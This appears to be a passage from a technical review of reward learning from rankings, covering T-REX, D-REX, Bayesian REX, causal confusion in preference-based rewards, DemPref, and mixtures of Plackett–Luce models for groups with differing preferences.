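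### Results on Atari games

The Atari demonstrations also came from partly trained PPO agents. The constant reward in the table is from a check that Brown, Goo and Niekum ran in the D-REX paper, where an agent's only reward was +1 for each step it survived. They did not report a figure for Hero.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human labels | Accuracy of human labels | Constant reward |
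|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% | 624 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. It also beat both imitation methods in seven of the eight. Each T-REX score is from the best of three training runs, so the scores somewhat overstate its performance.

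Some of these results look less impressive beside the last column, where a constant reward beats the best T-REX demonstration in five of the seven games with a figure. Staying alive and scoring go together in those games. T-REX did better than the constant reward everywhere except in Beam Rider, so it usually learned something more than survival. The best evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where a reward for survival is useless because an agent can do nothing indefinitely without scoring.

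The largest score in the table, for Q\*bert, is weak evidence for the learned reward. The learned returns correlated poorly with the true scores, and PPO learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had done. T-REX failed completely in Hero, where the player explores a maze and has several aims at once. Brown and colleagues saw the same weakness in maze games when they replaced the PPO recordings with games played by human novices, again ranked by true score. T-REX scored 20,000 in Video Pinball, where the best novice had 4,210, and also beat the best novice in Q\*bert and Space Invaders. But it did worse than the best novice in two maze games, scoring nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600, and less than half the best novice's score in Ms Pacman.

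Ranking twelve demonstrations takes little effort, since it needs at most 66 comparisons. Brown and colleagues contrast this with a 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 preference labels during training and beat its own best demonstration in only three of nine games. This contrast favours T-REX because the other method's demonstrations were on average 38 times better, and so harder to beat. The other method's final scores were higher than T-REX's in four of the seven games that both papers report.

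### Where the rankings came from

Almost all of these rankings came from the true scores, but the method is meant for tasks where nobody can write down the score. Brown and colleagues therefore also tested worse rankings.

T-REX was tested on Hopper at stage 1 with rankings corrupted by randomly swapping neighbouring demonstrations. Performance fell gradually as the share of misordered pairs rose, and T-REX coped with up to about 15%. This noise is fairly mild, since a few swaps mostly misorder demonstrations of similar quality.

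For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched pairs of videos side by side, with a short description of the game, and chose the better performance in each pair or "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They dropped pairs with a tie or a "Not Sure" majority, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. The labels' accuracy is given as 63% to 88% in the main text, but the appendix lists Enduro at 59%. Brown and colleagues consider these accuracies a worst case, because the workers had not given the demonstrations and some may have clicked at random.

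The policies trained on these labels beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Their success was not closely related to the accuracy of the labels. In Beam Rider, 37% of the labels were wrong, far above the 15% at which training still worked in Hopper, yet the policy did slightly better than with the true ranking. A constant reward does even better in that game, so the labels may have contributed little. In Enduro, where survival earns nothing, the human labels led to a score of almost zero instead of 587. The Seaquest result is more encouraging because the policy, trained on labels that were 80% accurate, narrowly beat the best demonstration in a game where the constant reward fails.

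T-REX can learn from fallible human judgements in some games. The evidence for this is limited to pairwise comparisons of a fixed set of recordings, because no one in the experiments ranked a whole list.

### Making a ranking out of noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) generates its own rankings from unranked demonstrations, using ten games for each Atari title or a single run of 1,000 steps for a robot. A network first learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, which is called behavioural cloning. Brown, Goo and Niekum then deliberately worsen the copy by making it take a random action with probability $\epsilon$.

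The Atari experiments used five noise levels from 0.02 to 1, with 20 games recorded at each. Every game with less noise ranks above every game with more, and games with equal noise remain unordered. This yields 4,000 ordered pairs of games, from which T-REX learns a reward function.

The method relies on the policy getting steadily worse as the noise increases. In a simple model with many possible actions, the copied policy chooses the best one with probability $q$, and the noisy version makes a mistake in a fraction $1 - q(1 - \epsilon)$ of its steps. If $q$ is 0.8, the mistake rate rises from 20% without noise to 60% at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 100% at $\epsilon = 1$. The model treats every state alike and assumes one good action in each. Brown, Goo and Niekum also measured the decline on two robots and seven Atari games and found it nearly steady in all of them. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026)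 objects that the decline may not be steady in more complex domains.

D-REX scored higher than the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, where the only demonstration scored 188, and 248 on Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 134. The gain on Seaquest was small (801 against 720), and on Pong D-REX did much worse than the best demonstration (−9.5 against 14).

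Although noise can replace human rankings in these results, the arm example suggests that rankings can still add information about which parts of their behaviour demonstrators would like to change. Suppose that the only demonstration is the nervous user's trajectory C. D-REX would rank noisy copies of C below the original. Those copies would probably wander closer to the box, so D-REX would learn to reward keeping away from it. D-REX couldn't find out that the user would have preferred A, because noise only shows how the user's behaviour differs from random behaviour. A person could supply that preference by ranking A above C.

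### Learning from recordings alone

T-REX needs a simulator to train the policy. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for game developers, who often have large collections of recorded play but no reward function. It ranks a sample of the recordings, trains a T-REX reward on the pairs and uses that reward to label every step in the collection. It then trains the policy on the labelled data alone, using TD3+BC, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that penalises actions that differ from the recorded ones.

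On twelve standard robot datasets, TROFI scored a total of 1,017, compared with 992 for the same algorithm using the true reward. Ranking just 5% of the trajectories (about ten for Hopper) usually reduced performance only slightly.

Surprisingly, a learned reward can work better than the true one. Sestini and colleagues found that the algorithm could predict future returns more accurately with the learned reward. When they rescaled the true reward on one dataset to resemble the learned one, the policy improved. At least on that dataset, the advantage seems to have come from the reward's scale rather than from better information about the task.

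The rankings again came from true returns. The ranking that Sestini and colleagues call human-generated is the true one with 20% of the trajectories moved. Moving them reduced the score from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in a 3D game. A constant reward scored 33.1 in the game, so the result there is weak evidence about the effect of noise. On a set of robot-hand tasks, TROFI scored a total of 128, against 707 for behavioural cloning. The true reward scored only 124, so the offline training caused the low score.

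### Rewarding the wrong thing

The most serious objection to T-REX is that it can learn to reward things that merely accompany success. In Pong, for example, the players lost every demonstrated game, the best one by six points. Brown and colleagues report that the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive result, presumably because the better players had lasted longer.

Brown, Goo and Niekum had similar trouble with D-REX. The learned function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes sat at the start screen indefinitely to collect it. They solved the problem by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them last. They concede that this fix builds some knowledge of the task into the reward, and that doing nothing may be the best policy in very risky situations.

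A more general reply is to measure how uncertain the learned reward is. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, introduced Bayesian REX, which samples many reward functions, drawing those that fit the pairs better more often. To make this fast, they first train a network with the T-REX loss and some tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting the next state. They then freeze everything except the last layer, so that a trajectory's return becomes a weighted sum of 64 features. These features are computed only once for each demonstration, so testing new weights takes a few multiplications. With 66 labelled pairs, a laptop drew 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. The older Bayesian form of IRL has to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate, which in these games takes more than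 ten hours.

Policies trained on the average of the sampled rewards beat the best demonstration in all five games tested, and beat T-REX in three of them. The sample can also reveal a bad policy. In Beam Rider, a policy that does nothing survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps. Its predicted return averaged 102.5 over the sample, compared with 57.6 for the best of four real policies. But the predictions for the do-nothing policy varied enormously. Their fifth percentile (the value that 95% of the sample exceeds) was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that real policy, so a cautious designer would have rejected the do-nothing policy.

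The same check worked less well in Breakout. The idle policy had a fifth percentile of 1.0, while an excellent policy that scored 401 points had one of −370. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so excellent play was unfamiliar too, and a low percentile can result from either idle or excellent play. Brown, Coleman and colleagues then added one recording of each policy to the ranking, placing the excellent one above the original twelve and the idle one below them. The idle policy's average fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the excellent policy's fifth percentile rose to 289.

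Bayesian REX treats the 66 pairs as independent answers. If they all come from one person's ranking, the sampled rewards will vary less than they should, which makes the percentiles less reliable.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that the problem can persist even with plentiful, error-free labels. They added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, ranked up to 324 of the resulting trajectories by true return, and trained on every pair, up to 52,326 in total. The table shows how well the learned reward predicted the order of new pairs and how often policies trained on that reward succeeded.

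| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward gave the bad policies higher returns than the good ones, so policy training did not cause the failures. In the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approaches the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction is almost always an improvement. The learned reward kept increasing even as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were slightly more common in good recordings, and the trained arm just spun.

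Researchers call this causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion when it occurs in reward learning. The paper also mentions a related failure in a game where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin.

High accuracy on new pairs offers little protection, since those pairs come from the same kind of recordings. Policy training then seeks out whatever states have the highest learned reward, including states that no recording contains. The guarantee that a learner with an accurate enough reward will beat the demonstrator has the same gap. Written out, Brown, Goo and Niekum's condition is

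$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2 \max_s |\epsilon(s)|}{1 - \gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the gap in behaviour between the trained policy and the best one, $\epsilon(s)$ is the error of the learned reward in state $s$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 in a single state adds 2 to the required shortfall. The maximum runs over all states, and a ranking gives information only about those in the recordings.

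Tien and colleagues also found that labeling mistakes did more harm than the Hopper experiment suggests. In one test, fewer than 3% of labels were wrong, yet policies got worse as the data grew. Their HalfCheetah results help explain the difference. With 7,140 pairs or more, the learned reward for HalfCheetah was roughly right, which agrees with T-REX. They point out that the true reward for this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input. The robot tasks in the T-REX experiments were therefore probably among the easier cases.

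Some remedies helped on particular tasks, and others did not help at all. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching task, but not feeding, where the misleading input was relevant. Scratching improved sharply once the network received a ready-made signal for a successful scratch. Penalising the policy for leaving the recorded states did not help, and neither did collecting new data during training. Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds in which they recorded ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training, but the policies remained poor. It is unclear why two extra recordings were enough in Breakout, but it may have helped that Brown, Coleman and colleagues already knew which bad behaviour to show.

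More judgements about similar recordings did not reliably help either. Increasing the number of pairs from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate at feeding from 6% to 60%, but reaching improved only from 4% to 10%, and scratching stayed at about 1%. In the feeding task, the most important recording to include in the ranking was one of the spoon going behind the patient's head, ranked near the bottom.

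## Learning from the whole ranking at once

T-REX uses a ranking only for the pairs it implies. The alternative is to fit a model that assigns a probability to the whole ranking, usually the Plackett–Luce model. This mainly gives the learner more information per question when all the judgements come from one person with one reward function. But if the judgements come from people who want different things, modelling the whole ranking can determine whether the learner can detect their disagreement at all.

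### Starting from a demonstration

Palan and colleagues combine rankings with demonstrations in a method called DemPref. They reason that a demonstration provides more information than an answer to a ranking question but is less accurate, because people struggle to control robots. DemPref therefore uses demonstrations to find the rough region where the right weights lie, and ranking questions to search within it.

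Before any demonstration, every weight vector $w$ of length one or less is equally likely. DemPref assumes that a person demonstrates a trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta^D w \cdot \Phi(\xi))$, so better trajectories are likelier. After $n$ demonstrations, its distribution over weights is

$$P(w \mid \xi^D_1, \dots, \xi^D_n) \propto \exp\Big(\beta^D \sum_{i=1}^{n} w \cdot \Phi(\xi^D_i)\Big).$$

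The parameter $\beta^D$ describes how well the person demonstrates. A separate parameter, $\beta^R$, describes how well they answer questions, so the learner can give more weight to the answers than to the demonstrations.

In this formula, DemPref leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one, even though the constant depends on $w$. This can exaggerate the effect of a bad demonstration. Suppose the nervous user demonstrates trajectory C, which has a return of −1/3 under the person's true weights, scaled to length one, and 5 under weights that reward only distance from the box. With $\beta^D = 1$, the formula makes the wrong weights $e^{5.33} = 207$ times as likely as the right ones. If A, B, C and D were the only possible trajectories, including the constant would reduce this factor to 3.2.

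Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in simulation on Driver, where a car has to drive safely down a highway, on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to reach a landing pad, and on the arm task. With one demonstration, DemPref did as well after 10 pairwise questions as the same algorithm without a demonstration did after 30 on Driver, 35 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the arm task. On the arm task, three demonstrations did worse than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of demonstrating that task well.

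DemPref then searches for new trajectories to ask about, aiming to rule out as much of the remaining distribution as it can, whichever trajectory the person prefers. With a complicated robot, the search can get stuck on trajectories whose comparison provides little information. Palan and colleagues address this with iterated correction, which stores the demonstration and shows it beside two new trajectories. The person's favourite of the three becomes the stored trajectory for the next question, so at least one option is always a reasonable attempt at the task.

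Iterated correction improved learning significantly in three of four tests, and it helped most when the demonstration was poor. With a poor demonstration, 10 questions with iterated correction matched about 20 without it on Lunar Lander, and far more than 25 on Driver. Part of the gain may come from showing an extra trajectory, since the standard questions show only two.

### Recording more than the favourite

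With three trajectories on the screen, the learner could ask for only the favourite. Palan and colleagues object that this would be "wasting a lot of information", because the person also has preferences between the other two. They ask for a full ranking instead. In their notation, $\xi_{\sigma(i)}$ is the trajectory that the person puts in place $i$ (here $\sigma$ is an ordering, not the logistic function), and a ranking $r_\sigma$ of $k$ trajectories has probability

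$$P(r_\sigma \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\exp(\beta^R\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_{\sigma(i)}))}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} \exp(\beta^R\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_{\sigma(j)}))}.$$

The last factor always equals one, so this is the Plackett–Luce formula with inverse temperature $\beta^R$. After each answer, DemPref multiplies the current probability of every $w$ by this quantity and rescales the results.

For example, suppose the learner assigns equal probability to two weight vectors for the arm. One is the true vector, (−2, −1, 2). The other, (−1, −2, 1), puts more emphasis on keeping low. (DemPref would use vectors a third as long and $\beta^R = 3$, which gives the same probabilities.) Both vectors make A the best of A, B and C, but only the true one ranks B above C.

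| Answer | Probability under the true weights | Probability under the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| A is the favourite | 0.665 | 0.727 |
| The ranking is A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.013 |

If the learner is told only that A is the favourite, its probability for the wrong weights rises slightly, to 52%. If it is told the full ranking, it gives the true weights a probability of 97%. This example makes full rankings look better than they usually would, because the two candidate sets of weights disagree about the order of exactly the two trajectories that a best-of-3 choice leaves unranked.

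Palan and colleagues tested the ranking update with simulated people on Driver and Lunar Lander. They left out the demonstrations and iterated correction so that only the type of answer varied. Each run had 25 questions with three or five trajectories each, and the learner received either the favourite or the full ranking. They measured success by the average cosine similarity between the learned and true weights, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Rankings did significantly better than favourites on both tasks, with either three or five trajectories. Ranking three trajectories did as well as choosing the best of five, which seems plausible because there are six ways to rank three trajectories and five ways to choose one from five.

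The test compared methods by the number of questions asked and ignored the effort each question takes. Ranking five trajectories takes a real person longer than picking the best one, and the test used simulated people, who don't get tired or careless. It also had no questions with only two trajectories, so it can't show that rankings beat pairwise comparisons.

Counting questions did make some sense for DemPref, because its questions were slow to compute. In the study with 15 people and a physical robot, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so the 15 questions took up about 11 of the roughly 30 minutes of training. Several participants complained about the wait. Participants judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref than with IRL, and more of them wanted to use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both), though they did not find it easier. But this study did not use iterated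 correction, so its questions were all pairwise, and no human ranked more than two trajectories in any of Palan and colleagues' experiments.

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) applied the Plackett–Luce likelihood to robot navigation. Its reward network takes a camera image and scores a possible command (a speed and a rate of turning). People did not rank the commands here either. Annotators looked at frames from recorded drives and answered five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left and whether it was in danger. A formula then ranked a grid of commands by how close they were to the driver's recorded command, or to a safer one if the annotator had flagged a problem. The formula also took into account which directions the annotator had allowed.

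An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trained on this reward reached the goal in 80%, 90% and 80% of ten runs in each of three real settings. With a hand-written reward, the same algorithm reached it in 50%, 10% and 0%. Seneviratne and colleagues favour the Plackett–Luce loss partly because it avoids comparing every pair of commands at every moment, which would take 1,225 comparisons each time for 50 commands. But they did not train a network on the pairs from the same rankings, so it is unclear whether fitting whole rankings contributed to the result.

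### Groups with opposite preferences

DemPref and HALO both learn a single reward function. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, by Myers and colleagues, considers the case where there are several. Their example is a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so the robot may knock something off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf is for toys. People can reasonably disagree about the best choice, and a single reward function fitted to everyone's answers may suit nobody.

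It isn't always possible to sort the answers into groups first. In driving data, for example, it is unclear where timid driving ends and aggressive driving begins. Learning a separate reward for each person leaves less data for each, and even one person may want different things at different times. A timid driver who is late for work, for instance, may want to drive more aggressively.

Suppose half the people give the arm recordings A, B and C returns of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them returns of 0, 1 and 2. The learner doesn't know who answered which question. People in the first group prefer A to B with probability 0.731 and people in the second with probability 0.269, so overall A wins half the time. A also wins half its comparisons with C, where the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. B wins half its comparisons with C too, so the results are the same as those from one person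 with no preferences.

Collecting more comparisons would not help. Since $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = 1$, two equally large groups that assign exactly opposite returns to the recordings split evenly on every pair, however many recordings they compare and however strong their preferences are. If everyone ranks all three recordings instead, the probabilities are different.

| Order | First group | Second group | Both groups together | One indifferent person |
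|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.486 | 0.024 | 0.255 | 0.167 |
| ACB | 0.179 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.167 |
| BAC | 0.216 | 0.029 | 0.122 | 0.167 |
| BCA | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.122 | 0.167 |
| CAB | 0.066 | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.167 |
| CBA | 0.024 | 0.486 | 0.255 | 0.167 |

The two groups' favourite orders, ABC and CBA, each appear about twice as often as any of the other four. An indifferent person would give all six orders equally often.

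People may also split evenly on a pair because they have no strict preference but the form requires them to pick something. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that anonymous two-way choices cannot distinguish this from lasting disagreement between people, and that a better estimator would not help because the information isn't in the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues make a similar argument about language models and therefore recommend richer feedback, such as three-way answers.

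A designer who only wants a compromise between the groups might aim for their average reward, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can learn it from anonymous preferences. Suppose half the people favour A over B by 4 and the other half favour B over A by 1. The average reward difference is 1.5 in favour of A, and A wins about 63% of comparisons. But A would win just as often if everyone favoured it by 0.51.

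### Keeping each ranking in one piece

Myers and colleagues assume that there are $M$ reward functions with weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$, and that a share $\alpha_m$ of the rankings comes from the reward function with weights $w_m$. The probability of a ranking is then an average over the reward functions, weighted by their shares:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, P_m(\tau_1 \succ \dots \succ \tau_K).$$

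Here $P_m$ is the Plackett–Luce probability with returns $w_m \cdot \Phi(\tau)$, so this is a mixture of Plackett–Luce models. Each $P_m$ is the probability of a whole ranking, so all the places in a ranking must come from the same group. The learner can therefore estimate which group each ranking came from. In the example, someone who answers A, B, C belongs to the first group with probability 0.486/(0.486 + 0.024), or 95%. For someone who only says that A beats B, the probability is 73%.

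Breaking the rankings into pairs can remove the evidence that there are two groups. If the learner treats each pair as a separate answer that could have come from either group, every pair in the example has probability one half, and all six orders get the same product of 0.125. A learner could avoid this by multiplying the pair probabilities within each group before averaging over the groups. This works because it keeps the judgements from one ranking together, which the Plackett–Luce formula also does.

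Myers and colleagues' algorithm draws 100 samples of the weights and shares, favouring those that fit the rankings collected so far well. It then picks the next question by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about these values.

### How long the rankings have to be

Rankings of three items may show that a population contains groups without showing what each group prefers. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which fits mixtures of Plackett–Luce models to rankings of language model responses, gives a simple example. Half the people rank four responses E, F, G, H and the other half rank them F, E, H, G. In a second population, half rank them E, F, H, G and the other half F, E, G, H. If each person sees only three of the responses, both populations give the same rankings in the same proportions. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer E to F also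 prefer G to H, and rankings of three responses can't show that.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) showed in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that when $M$ groups each rank the same $K$ items and $K \le 2M - 1$, there are always different mixtures that give every ranking the same probability. Two groups therefore need rankings of at least four items, and Zhao and colleagues proved that four are enough. They conjectured that $2M$ items are also enough for more than two groups.

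They also proved a weaker guarantee that covers more groups. For $K \ge 6$, the mixture is generically identifiable if

$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor!$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. "Generically" means that exceptions may exist but are so rare that returns and shares drawn at random would have zero probability of being one. (Calling the first group the second and vice versa doesn't count as a difference.)

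| Ranking size $K$ | Most groups that could be identifiable without exceptions | Most groups covered by the generic guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 24 |

Myers and colleagues therefore ask people to rank six trajectories. They want to learn two reward functions, and six is the smallest $K$ for which the formula gives at least 2, since $\lfloor 4/2 \rfloor! = 2$ but $\lfloor 3/2 \rfloor! = 1$. The original theorem assumes that each person ranks every item. Myers and colleagues extended it to questions that show $K$ trajectories from a larger collection. The extension works because any two different mixtures must differ on some set of $K$ trajectories.

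The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and according to Zhao and colleagues' result, rankings of four would be enough for two groups. Myers and colleagues' second reason for using six is to get more information from each question.

A learning algorithm still returns an answer when these limits are violated. Zhao and colleagues mention a study that fitted four Plackett–Luce groups to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election and interpreted the groups as voting blocs. Four groups require at least eight candidates, so a completely different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

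Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking size by training a small language model on artificial rankings, each of two to eight items, that came from two to four groups. The model recovered the true groups when the rankings were long enough, but with pairs it assigned rankings to groups no better than guessing when there were three or four groups.

They also tried to lengthen rankings without collecting more human judgements. They generated extra responses with a language model and placed them, unordered, below the responses that people had ranked. Tripling the length in this way improved performance by 4.6%. Trained ranking models scored more than 81% of the generated responses below the existing ones, so the assumed order is roughly right. However, their proof that the longer rankings identify the groups allows any response to rank first, while the procedure always puts the generated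 ones last, so the proof probably does not apply to the data the procedure creates.

### Tests with two reward functions

Myers and colleagues ran their experiments on Lunar Lander, with 1,000 recorded trajectories, and on the banana task, with 351 recordings of a real robot. They first simulated 100 pairs of people with random reward weights, each pair answering 15 random questions. The error of a model with two reward functions fell with more answers, but the error of a model with one did not. This was almost certain to happen, because a single weight vector can't match two different ones.

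Most of their other experiments compare ways of choosing the ranking questions. With simulated people, choosing by information gain needed fewer questions than choosing at random to predict new rankings equally well, about 35% fewer on Lunar Lander and 25% fewer on the banana task. On Lunar Lander, policies trained on the resulting rewards also earned more of the true reward.

Two online studies then tested the method with people. In the Lunar Lander study, 24 participants were told with each question either to land softly on the pad (60% of the time) or to stay in the air as long as possible (40%). The algorithm was not given the instructions. For the banana task, 26 participants worked in pairs, and one member of the pair, drawn at random, answered each question. Every participant or pair answered 40 questions, ranking six trajectories in each. Fifteen of the questions were chosen by information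 gain, another 15 were chosen at random, and the last 10 were used to test the predictions.

On Lunar Lander, choosing questions by information gain took 9 or 10 questions to predict as well as random selection did after 15, about 35% fewer. On the banana task, it took about 10% fewer. In both studies, learning was significantly faster than with random selection over the whole run.

Both percentages compare one set of ranking questions with another, so they show that choosing the questions well helps when people are already giving rankings. Nobody in these studies answered pairwise questions, so the savings don't show whether rankings are more efficient than pairwise comparisons.

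An additional analysis gives some idea of how well the learned rewards predicted people's rankings. Myers and colleagues compared their two-reward model with a single reward made by adding up the features of everyone's top-ranked trajectories. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the test rankings, where higher is better. Guessing at random among the 720 possible orders of six trajectories would score −6.58.

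| Task | Single reward | Two rewards | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | −8.23 | −5.91 | −6.58 |
| Banana task | −5.21 | −4.70 | −6.58 |

On Lunar Lander, where the two instructions often conflict, the single reward did worse than guessing, while the two-reward model gave the actual rankings about twice the probability that guessing would. On the banana task, the two-reward model's advantage over the single reward was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The single reward is a weak baseline because it ignores everything below first place and has a fixed length, so it can't represent indifference. A single Plackett–Luce model fitted to the full rankings would have been a fairer baseline.

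### Do the answers have to be rankings?

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, with at least five items, anonymous pairwise comparisons generically identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models. The cases in which comparisons fail, such as the groups with exactly opposite returns, are therefore exceptions. Myers and colleagues conclude from these exceptions that comparison-based methods cannot be extended to several reward functions.

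Counting equations makes the number five plausible. With $n$ items, the two groups have $2(n-1)$ unknown differences in return and one unknown share, while pairwise comparisons supply $n(n-1)/2$ probabilities. Four items therefore give fewer equations than unknowns (6 against 7), and five give more (10 against 9). Fang and colleagues describe the proof as closing a long-standing gap.

Comparisons can reveal two groups. Suppose the groups in the earlier example are unequal, with 60% of people in the first and 40% in the second. A now beats B 54.6% of the time, which is odds of 1.20, and B beats C equally often. If everyone shared one reward function, the odds would multiply along the chain, and A would beat C with odds of 1.45, or 59.2% of the time. A actually beats C 57.6% of the time, so one Bradley–Terry model can't fit the data.

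But the mismatch is tiny. It would take more than 4,000 comparisons between A and C to put the two percentages two standard errors apart. The same groups are much easier to detect from rankings. The best single Plackett–Luce model makes CBA the rarest order, at 13%, but the two groups actually produce it 21% of the time, and fewer than 100 rankings would put those two figures two standard errors apart. Zhang and colleagues explicitly set aside such statistical difficulties and assume that the learner knows every probability exactly. Their theorem refutes the claim that comparisons can never work, but rankings may still be far more practical.

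There are also cheaper answers than full rankings that carry the missing information. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, proved that best-of-2, best-of-3 and best-of-4 choices together identify two groups without exceptions, even if different people answer each question. Their proof uses a simple subtraction. B is the better of B and C either because B is the best of all three recordings, or because A is the best and B comes second. So

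$$P(ABC) = P(B \text{ best of } B, C) - P(B \text{ best of } A, B, C).$$

With the two equal groups from the table, this gives 0.5 − 0.245 = 0.255, the same probability as from the rankings. A learner can therefore reconstruct the distribution of rankings by asking people only for their favourite, if it varies the number of options. Subtracting one estimate from another combines their errors, so this may take more answers.

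The learner can also keep track of who gave each answer. Suppose that someone from one of the two equal groups compares A with B and then B with C. If the two answers are independent given the group, they point in the same direction (A over B and B over C, or the reverse of both) with probability $0.731^2 + 0.269^2 = 0.607$. For an indifferent person, the probability is 0.5. The correlation between one person's answers therefore helps distinguish the two groups from indifferent people, but the learner loses this evidence when it pools the answers anonymously.

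Zhang and colleagues review several methods that use such links. Wu and colleagues have every user compare all the pairs, while Oh and Shah need only a few comparisons from the same type of user. Zhang and colleagues note that a ranking of $n$ items likewise contains $n - 1$ comparisons known to come from one person. So the main advantage of a ranking for finding groups is that it keeps several judgements from the same source together, which labelled comparisons can also do.

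Grouping comparisons by person does not always work. Participants in the Lunar Lander study switched between two aims from one question to the next, so grouping their answers by participant would have mixed the aims. The learner would have to group comparisons that one person made with the same aim, for example by asking several in a row under one instruction. Myers and colleagues suggest that people could build each ranking from several pairwise comparisons.

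### Choosing the number of groups

Both *MoPLEx* and Myers and colleagues' method require the designer to choose $M$ before learning starts. Myers and colleagues say this may be difficult, and suggest fitting the model with several values of $M$ to find the true number.

One of Myers and colleagues' own simulations, however, suggests that predictive accuracy may not reveal how many groups there are. They generated rankings of six items from five reward functions, then fitted models with one, three, five and seven reward functions. The models with five and seven predicted new rankings best, but only the model with one was significantly worse. Myers and colleagues welcome this result because it means that a wrong $M$, the number of reward functions in the model, does little harm as long as it is large enough. But a designer who looked only at the predictions could easily have settled on three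 reward functions or seven, and would then have trained a policy on each.

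## Asking small questions that are easy to answer

A learner can also ask small questions and choose them carefully. *Asking Easy Questions* makes the strongest case for this. Bıyık and colleagues choose each question by weighing the information they expect from the answer against how hard the question will be for the person to answer. In one of their examples, a household robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart.

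### What the 2019 papers asked people

In *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al. 2019), the person picks the best of K trajectories. The paper is sometimes listed as work on rankings, but it mentions them only in a parenthesis in the related work, which notes that people could rank the trajectories instead.

One of these citations is in a journal article by Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Its reference list shows that it cites a different paper for rankings, *The Green Choice* by Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2019). That paper didn't collect rankings either. Its 21 participants each answered 40 questions about how to travel, each time choosing either to walk or to take one of four roads with different prices and travel times.

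The 2019 paper on rewards that change over time, led by Basu, uses choices rather than full rankings. Its questions are what Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls hierarchical. The person watches an opening scene and picks one of several continuations, then picks again among continuations of that one. In the journal article that combines easy questions with DemPref, people also choose only a favourite, although Palan and colleagues had given DemPref a formula for full rankings.

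### Updating the weights after an answer

As in DemPref, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights $w$ and updates it by Bayes' rule after each answer $q$ to a question $Q$:

$$P(w \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\, P(w).$$

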